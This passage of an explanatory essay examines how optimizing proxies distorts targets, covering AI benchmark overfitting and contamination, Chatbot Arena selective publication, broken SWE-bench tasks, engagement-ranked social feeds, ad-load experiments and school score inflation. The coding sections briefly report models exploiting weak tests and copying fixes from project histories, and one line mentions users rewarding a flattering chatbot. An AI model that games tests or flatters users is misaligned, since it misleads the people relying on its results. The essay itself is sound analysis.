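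The researchers found some overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores that were too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as expected if teams were adapting to the public scores. But the effects were small. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the top submissions' public accuracy was about one point higher than their private accuracy.

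*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring and concludes that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. However, half of the competitions it displays are the ones with the largest average gaps, so they show that large gaps happen but not that they are common. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) accepts the earlier finding, which its authors say "deeply surprised" them.

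### Why the scores held up

Part of the explanation is that the error in these scores is small. For a model with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the error due to chance has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If the true accuracies of competing models have a standard deviation of 5 points, Gao and colleagues' formula for independent, normal errors implies that more than 99% of the gain in score from choosing higher-scoring models is a gain in true accuracy.

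The share falls to half if the models are so close that their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On a test with 90 questions, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of more than 4 points. This fits the Kaggle results, where the trouble was mostly among the top submissions and in competitions with tiny tests. The formula doesn't cover adaptive tricks such as the voting scheme, so something else must explain why those did little damage.

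Mania and colleagues propose that similarity between models limits overfitting to a reused test. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When a test happens to contain many photographs that are easy for all models, every score rises together, so choosing the highest score doesn't select for that luck. A thousand similar models therefore have far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models for which Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate ImageNet scores, though the calculation assumes that the models were fixed before any were tested.

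Having many categories may also help. On a yes-or-no question, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 categories it leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved a tighter upper limit on the damage that adaptive testing can do when there are many categories. For 500 tests on ImageNet, their result lowers the limit from about ten percentage points to about one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

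Researchers' habits may also protect benchmarks. Researchers learn much less about the test if they react only to scores that beat the previous record. *The Ladder* proposed a leaderboard that enforces this. Nobody has worked out how much each explanation contributes.

Repeated scoring can still inflate the top result on a small test, even if its questions stay secret. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, an AI competition, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. If 10,000 independent models each had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would score about 69% on 100 tasks. Real entries resemble each other, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller.

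### When the questions are in the training data

Image researchers mostly kept test images out of training. Language model developers find this harder because they train on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers also circulate.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

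Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, whatever their size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large gaps could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of them.

A small gap doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. Suppose two models have each memorized the answers to a random 20% of the old problems. One can solve 60% of new problems, so it scores 68% on the old test, a gap of 8 points. The other can solve 95% and scores 96%, a gap of only 1 point, because it could already solve most of the problems it memorized. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation for the leading models. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that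 the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

The gaps also have causes other than memorization. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger gaps, but there were clear exceptions. One of the most overfit models assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which may have passed on information about the solutions. Developers can also collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or choose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. In either case the score rises faster than general ability, even though the model was never trained on a test question.

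### Testing many models and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, uses prompts from its users instead of a fixed set of questions. Users type in whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo-style scores, in which a model with a 17-point lead over another wins about 52% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This practice is best-of-n sampling, with whole models as the candidates and the Arena score as the proxy.

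The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depend on how much the simulated models differ, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in.

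Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena points out that the margins of error for the identical models, about 20 points each, overlap as they should. The 38-point gap between the different versions is at the edge of what chance could explain, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

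In the experiment with identical versions, choosing the higher score selects only for luck, and new votes will remove the advantage. In the one with different versions, the winner may keep its lead however many people vote. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is fair if the target is what Arena users prefer, but new votes won't make the scores a better measure of general quality, because a version that wins through an appealing style will keep winning.

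A further experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that a model can improve on the Arena without improving much on other tasks. They trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions modelled on the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Scores on the two have a correlation of 98.6% among existing models, but this might not hold for models trained to do well on one of them.

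LMArena said it would let every company test multiple versions. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, its score would be labeled provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The software developer Simon Willison criticized the site's first public reply for not addressing selective publication. When the other scores are hidden, readers who don't know how many versions a company tested can't correct for the selection.

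### Coding benchmarks that developers abandoned

In 2026, the main problems with coding benchmarks were contamination and faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. For each one, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. Within about 18 months of the release, the best models passed 80.9% of the tasks.

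OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or instructions were so flawed that even a perfect programmer would struggle to pass. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. These faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 84%, so the leading models had almost no room left for legitimate improvement.

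Models could still score higher by remembering tasks from training. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some of them. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a later version of the software, which had introduced a feature that the hidden tests required.

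OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

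The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Some of those passes were probably easy, because the faults include tests that accept incomplete solutions, the same weakness that models learn to exploit in training. But even if models went from failing all the broken tasks to passing all of them, at least 27 points of the 57-point rise must have come from the other tasks.

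OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks from scratch. The tasks would at least have no published solutions when models first attempt them.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A coding benchmark with new tasks and fair tests could still be too narrow. Software maintainers want code that works, but they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not break anything else.

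METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68% to adjust for the reviewers' strictness.

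After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Poor code quality was one reason for the rejections, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models.

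Success by the maintainers' standard also improved from older to newer models, but by 9.6 points a year less than success on the tests. The test results therefore seem to overstate the improvement by the maintainers' standard, though the evidence for this is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

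## Recommender systems that rank by engagement

Social media companies seldom ask people whether a post was worth reading. They rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely a person is to click, reply, repost or keep watching. Researchers have compared this proxy with several possible goals: what users say they want to see, whether they keep coming back over months (*retention*), their general well-being, and the quality of the posts.

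### From predictions to a feed

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on evidence from staff of seven large platforms and from outside researchers. The core of a typical ranking formula is a weighted sum of model-predicted probabilities, one for each kind of engagement with a post.

Suppose a ranking formula counts a reply ten times as much as a click. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.50, so it ranks higher. If a reply counted only twice as much as a click, the first post would rank higher, with 0.22 to the second's 0.18. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms.

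Companies also select among formulas. They typically test a proposed change for one or two weeks and launch it if the chosen metrics improve.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform longer. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months their time on the platform fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ordinary feed. The ordinary feeds on all three platforms also used signals other than engagement, so predictions of engagement don't account for the whole difference.

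### An audit of Twitter's ranking

People may spend more time on a feed without preferring what it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

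The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
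| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users judged engagement ranking slightly better than no ranking overall, but worse for political content. An average over the whole feed would have hidden the worse result for politics, just as an average over many coding tasks can hide the few in which a model exploited the checks.

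Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preference is therefore an imperfect proxy too, if the target includes how people regard their opponents.

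The audit was also a mild test of ranking by stated preference. Keeping the better half of a pool is only 0.7 nats of optimization, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the pool. The audit compares three rankings at one moment and doesn't vary the strength of any of them, so it can't show whether users would have been more satisfied with a weaker engagement ranking.

### What happened when platforms added other signals

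Many of the platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. The relation between engagement and quality may also worsen among the posts with the highest reach. In an internal Facebook analysis, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, did worse than average in surveys that asked whether posts were good or bad for the world.

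Such correlations are easy to misread, because researchers often see only the posts that a feed has selected. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated and normally distributed, and a feed shows the 10% of posts with the highest sum of the two. Among those posts, the two have a correlation of −0.71, because a post with low engagement is shown only if its quality is high. The workshop participants knew of this problem but thought they often had enough evidence of a real negative relation.

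Some of that relation comes from people who tailor their posts to the ranking. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted material that had already attracted high engagement.

Most platforms now give substantial weight to measures of quality, and the effect on engagement can reverse over time. Facebook removed many quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active overall. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's within three months. In both cases, a test of the usual length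 would have favoured the wrong choice. Each experiment compared only two settings, so the results support giving quality more weight but don't show how much weight is best.

Surveys offer another signal. Five of the seven platforms asked some users about individual posts, trained models on the answers and used the predictions for everyone. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that accuracy, choosing posts with predictions one standard deviation higher improves the actual answers by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

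### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its news feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, such as conversations among friends and family, and presented the change as good for people's well-being. The new proxy still measured engagement, but the company thought it was closer to what people valued.

Internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest that the new ranking made little difference to users' own assessments. In a 2018 test, it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% compared with users who kept the old ranking. A 2019 document describes effects on satisfaction and relevance that were barely significant or not significant. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for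 six months.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. The Wall Street Journal later reported on leaked analyses in which highly engaging posts about politics and health were of low quality. The newspaper also reported that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed.

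These tests can't rule out wider harm. If publishers responded to the new ranking by writing more provocative posts, people on the old ranking saw those posts too, so comparing the two groups would miss much of the effect. The tests also cover only the old formula and the new one, so they can't show how the results change with the amount of optimization.

### When longer sessions mean happier users

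Engagement can be a good proxy for some content and a bad one for other content, even if a company cares only about its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a model of a person who has both considered and impulsive preferences. The paper treats the considered preferences as what the person really wants. The impulsive ones are like the urge to reach for one more potato chip.

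The person looks at a series of posts. Each post is worth v on average while the person is still interested, and looking at it means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each post, the person stays interested with probability q. Once interest ends, the person would like to leave, but each post has probability p of triggering an impulse to look at another. The paper calls p the content's *moreishness*.

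A session therefore has two parts. The part the person wants lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post yields a net benefit of v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W. Together:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both quantities are zero.

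A company that sees only session length can't tell whether it has raised q, which helps the user, or moreishness, p, which by itself does harm. The two effects often occur together, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose W is 1, q is 0.8, and v rises with p according to v = 1.2 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness, p | Session length, in posts | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
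| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The benefit rises, peaks at p = 0.5 and declines smoothly, dropping below its starting level once p exceeds 0.75. Engagement, the proxy, keeps rising to about 9.2 posts, then falls to zero when the person quits. In this model, that sudden drop comes only after the target has lost all its value, so a company watching session length would get no warning that the benefit was declining.

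The model assumes that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile and can stay away if it won't. If they can't, visits could leave them worse off while engagement continues to rise. The model suggests why retention is usually a better proxy than time spent in a session. In the model, people decide on reflection whether to come back, but impulse can prolong a visit, much as it can lead people to give a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up.

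### How many advertisements people will tolerate

Advertising is one of the few areas where companies have tested several levels of optimization pressure. The proxy is short-run revenue, which rises with the number of ads. The target is long-run revenue, which also depends on whether people keep visiting and paying attention to the ads.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the delayed effect in its search engine. One group of users saw a changed set of ads every day for months. Each day, Google also showed the changed ads to a new comparison group, for that day only, drawn from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the usual ads. Both groups saw the same kind of page on any given day, so a difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned.

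Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Their willingness moved gradually towards a new level, along roughly exponential curves. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business. It had therefore probably been showing more ads than was best in the long run. But the ten changes varied both how many ads Google showed and how it chose them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of ads.

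Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran something closer to a proper dose experiment. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 35 million listeners, each assigned to one of nine advertising levels for 21 months. The levels combined three, four or six interruptions an hour with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per interruption. Listeners heard fewer ads than planned, partly because Pandora couldn't always fill the slots. The last column of the table is a rough estimate that multiplies ads per hour by hours of listening.

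| Planned interruptions × ads | Ads heard per hour | Listening in the final month (usual level = 100) | Total ads heard (usual level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| 4 × 1 | 3.1 | 101.1 | 86 |
| 4 × 1.5 (usual) | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 × 2 | 4.3 | 98.2 | 115 |
| 6 × 2 | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%, and the relation was nearly linear across all nine levels. Goli and colleagues tested for a curve and found no significant one. Within this range, listeners did not suddenly leave once ads passed some threshold.

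If a is the number of ads per hour, listening is about 107.6 − 2.08a, and total ads heard are proportional to a(107.6 − 2.08a). Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to best-of-n sampling. Pandora's curve peaks at about 26 ads an hour, five times the highest level tested, so the calculation mainly shows that the experiment stayed far below the peak. Pandora's highest level reduced listening but probably still delivered about a third more ads. Google may have reached its peak sooner because people who learn to ignore search ads stop clicking them, whereas a radio ad plays whether or not the listener pays attention.

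The effect on listening kept growing for 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have underestimated it by a factor of three. A later Pandora experiment, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, also found that listening took more than a year to settle.

LinkedIn's results differed from Pandora's. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine posts. More ads raised revenue and lowered click rates, but the additional effects that built up over three months were much smaller than the immediate ones. Most of these additional effects were still changing when the paper appeared, so LinkedIn's much shorter measurement period may explain part of the difference.

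### Checking a short-run metric against past experiments

Companies can't wait a year before every decision, so they look for short-run metrics that predict long-run results. They collect past experiments that ran long enough to measure both, and plot how much each change moved the short-run metric against how much it eventually moved the long-run one. If the points lie near a line, they can use its slope to forecast a change's long-run effect from a two-week test.

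This is stronger evidence than a correlation between users. People who watch more videos may also stay on a platform longer because they like it more, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when a company gets everyone to watch more. Among Pandora listeners, comparisons without randomization gave the wrong sign for the effect of ads on paid subscriptions.

The main difficulty is a shortage of long experiments. Each of Google's data points took about three months to produce. Hohnhold and colleagues describe this as "extremely small data" and warn that several of the experiments tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. Their models predicted the effects of many changes to ads, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict. Similarly, according to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms can test only a small subset of the possible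 combinations of ranking weights, and there is no consensus on how to find the ones that maximize retention.

The slope describes changes of the size and kind that the company has already tried. In the potato-chip example, suppose all past experiments kept moreishness between 0 and 0.25. Over that range, each extra post in a session is associated with about two more units of benefit. Extending the line to nine-post sessions predicts a benefit of 9, but the true benefit is 0.2. The metric would have passed validation and been a good guide to small changes.

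Using the metric also changes which experiments a company runs. Once teams can launch only changes that raise the metric, they will look for such changes, including kinds that were rare in the old data. Goodhart's law applies to this metric too, so the company has to keep running some long experiments to check that it still predicts retention.

### Field experiments on re-ranked feeds

Outside researchers can now test new rankings without a platform's help by using a browser extension to rearrange posts. The largest such test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The alternatives favoured posts such as constructive comments, reliable news or material likely to appeal to both parties.

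On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations). The rankings had no significant effect on the other seven of the ten main outcomes, including well-being and knowledge of the news.

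Testing ten outcomes at the 5% level gives up to a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, so the small fall in hostility needs other evidence to support it. All five rankings did move hostility in the same direction, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in a 10-day experiment on X. People's feelings about the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when they were shown fewer hostile political posts, and cooled by about 2 points when they were shown more, according to Northeastern Global News. These results are consistent with a linear effect, though three levels of exposure are too few to establish one.

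The increase in time on X suggests that its normal ranking wasn't maximizing even the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers. The worse reported experiences show that moving away from engagement doesn't automatically bring a feed closer to what users want. However, Stray and colleagues changed what the ranking favoured instead of just weakening the existing ranking.

Earlier experiments, run with Meta around the 2020 election, found no effect on polarization from chronological feeds, from removing reshared posts or from showing fewer like-minded sources. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. With effects that small, a curve of almost any shape could go undetected. None of these feed experiments varied the weight on predicted engagement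 in steps, so they can't show whether satisfaction peaks, levels off or drops sharply as that weight grows.

The effect of switching feeds can depend on which feed users had first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Nature Asia reports that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. They could keep following those activists after the algorithm was switched off, which is likely one reason for the difference. Reducing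 the optimization may therefore not reverse its effects on users.

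## School tests with consequences attached

American officials have used test scores for decades to judge pupils, teachers, schools, districts and states, as Ho and Polikoff (2025) describe in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*. The score is the proxy, and the target is what pupils know and can do in the whole subject. Optimization pressure comes from the consequences of a score, called its *stakes*. After low scores, a pupil may have to repeat a year, a teacher may lose a bonus, or outsiders may intervene in a school.

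A maths test has room for only a few dozen questions, so it covers only a sample of the subject. Its score reflects pupils' knowledge of the whole subject as long as they do about as well on the topics it leaves out. When results carry consequences, teachers have a reason to focus on the topics and question types the test includes. Scores can then rise faster than pupils' knowledge of maths, which researchers call *score inflation*. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) points out that even an uninflated score would be an incomplete measure of what people want from schools.

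### Checking one test against another

Researchers detect score inflation with an *audit test*, a second, no-stakes test of the same subject. Pupils who have learned more maths should do better on both tests, but learning only to handle one test's questions should raise scores on that test alone. If scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations on the test with stakes and by 0.1 on the audit test, only a quarter of the gain has carried over.

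The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Schools have little reason to prepare for it, because it produces no scores for individual pupils or schools.

Two tests of the same subject never cover exactly the same topics, so some real learning may not show up on the audit test. Pupils may try less hard when nothing depends on the result, but this distorts the comparison of gains only if their effort changes over time. When the audit gain is close to zero, the ratio of the two gains becomes huge or meaningless, so the difference between them is more informative.

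### A district that went back to its old test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

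| Year and test | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, old test, with stakes | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test, with stakes | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test, with stakes | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, old test, without stakes | 3.83 | 3.4 |

Published maths scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then rose rapidly after 1987 and recovered within three years. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 did four months worse than pupils had in 1986.

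The 1986 score was probably inflated too, because the old test had carried the stakes until then, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that pupils knew less maths than in 1986. It is fairer to compare the new test in 1987 with the old test in 1990, when schools had little recent practice with either. After an adjustment for the old test's easier norms, the median maths score is 3.7 both times. Achievement had probably changed very little, while schools had lost about half a year of test-specific skill and built it up again. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scales. It also shows almost no change in reading, where scores on the new test never recovered.

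Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had stopped trying on tests that didn't count. A few weeks after the official test, they gave some pupils another version of it without stakes, and the scores differed by no more than a month. So the pupils were still trying, and they hadn't just memorized the official questions. But their skill depended on the style of the test. On a test with the same content but other kinds of question, pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty using results from other districts.

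*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that the evidence that stakes cause score inflation is thin and relies heavily on one unnamed district with unnamed tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the result. Later studies used named tests in named places.

### Kentucky and Texas against the national assessment

In the 1990s, Kentucky's teachers could earn bonuses worth millions of dollars statewide if scores rose, and schools could face sanctions if they didn't, according to Education Week (1998). In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron found that maths gains on the state test were roughly four times as large as those on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years while NAEP scores stayed flat.

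Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. The gain was in doubt because schools had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test, but a second analysis found it to be real (Hoff 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). Pupils may take longer to become better readers than to get used to a test, in which case an early audit would overestimate how much of the gain in test scores was inflation. The later rise could also have had other causes.

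In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores affected the evaluation and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, a ratio of 2.4. For black and Hispanic pupils, the gains were as high as 0.49 on the state test but only 0.15 on NAEP, a ratio of up to 3.3.

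The audit score therefore rose in Texas, but reading scores also rose nationwide. In reading, only white pupils in Texas gained more than their counterparts nationwide, by 0.08 standard deviations. But in fourth-grade maths, Texas pupils' NAEP gains were 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national gains.

The gap between white and black pupils also shrank a great deal on the state test while widening slightly on NAEP. By 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. One possible explanation is that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. Another is that the state test was too easy for some pupils, which would have held down the highest scores and made the gap look smaller.

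Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests a few weeks after the state one. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on the other maths test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between schools' average scores on the two maths tests was only 0.02. School averages on the three other tests, by contrast, had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other.

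Differences in preparation between schools could produce this pattern. Pupils in the same school get similar coaching, so it hardly affects how they rank against each other, but it can change how the schools rank. If so, the state score still gave some indication of which pupils knew more, but almost none of which schools taught better. *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability*, published by the teachers' union AFT, argues similarly that uneven score inflation leads people to misidentify which schools and programs are successful. With only twenty schools, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from schools they hadn't chosen to represent the state.

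### Chicago's probation and promotion rules

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which its schools had used for years. Schools went on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national average in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 needed minimum scores in reading and maths to move up. Those who fell short went to summer school, and most of those who failed again repeated the year.

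Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared the results with predictions based on pupils' backgrounds and earlier trends. By 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in maths and 0.20 in reading. Scores did not rise similarly in five other midwestern cities without a comparable policy.

The audit test was Illinois's own exam. Chicago's scores on it were already rising before 1996 and kept rising afterward, without a comparable jump. After allowing for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state exam scores. Because the extra gain from the policy was about zero, there is no meaningful ratio.

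This comparison may understate how much students learned under the policy. Before 1996, the state exam mattered more than the Iowa test, because newspapers published its results and Illinois used them to put weak schools on a watch list. When Chicago attached consequences to the Iowa test instead, schools may have stopped preparing students for the state exam. If students then lost skills specific to that exam, as they did in the district that changed tests, the loss could have hidden some real learning.

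### How schools raised their scores

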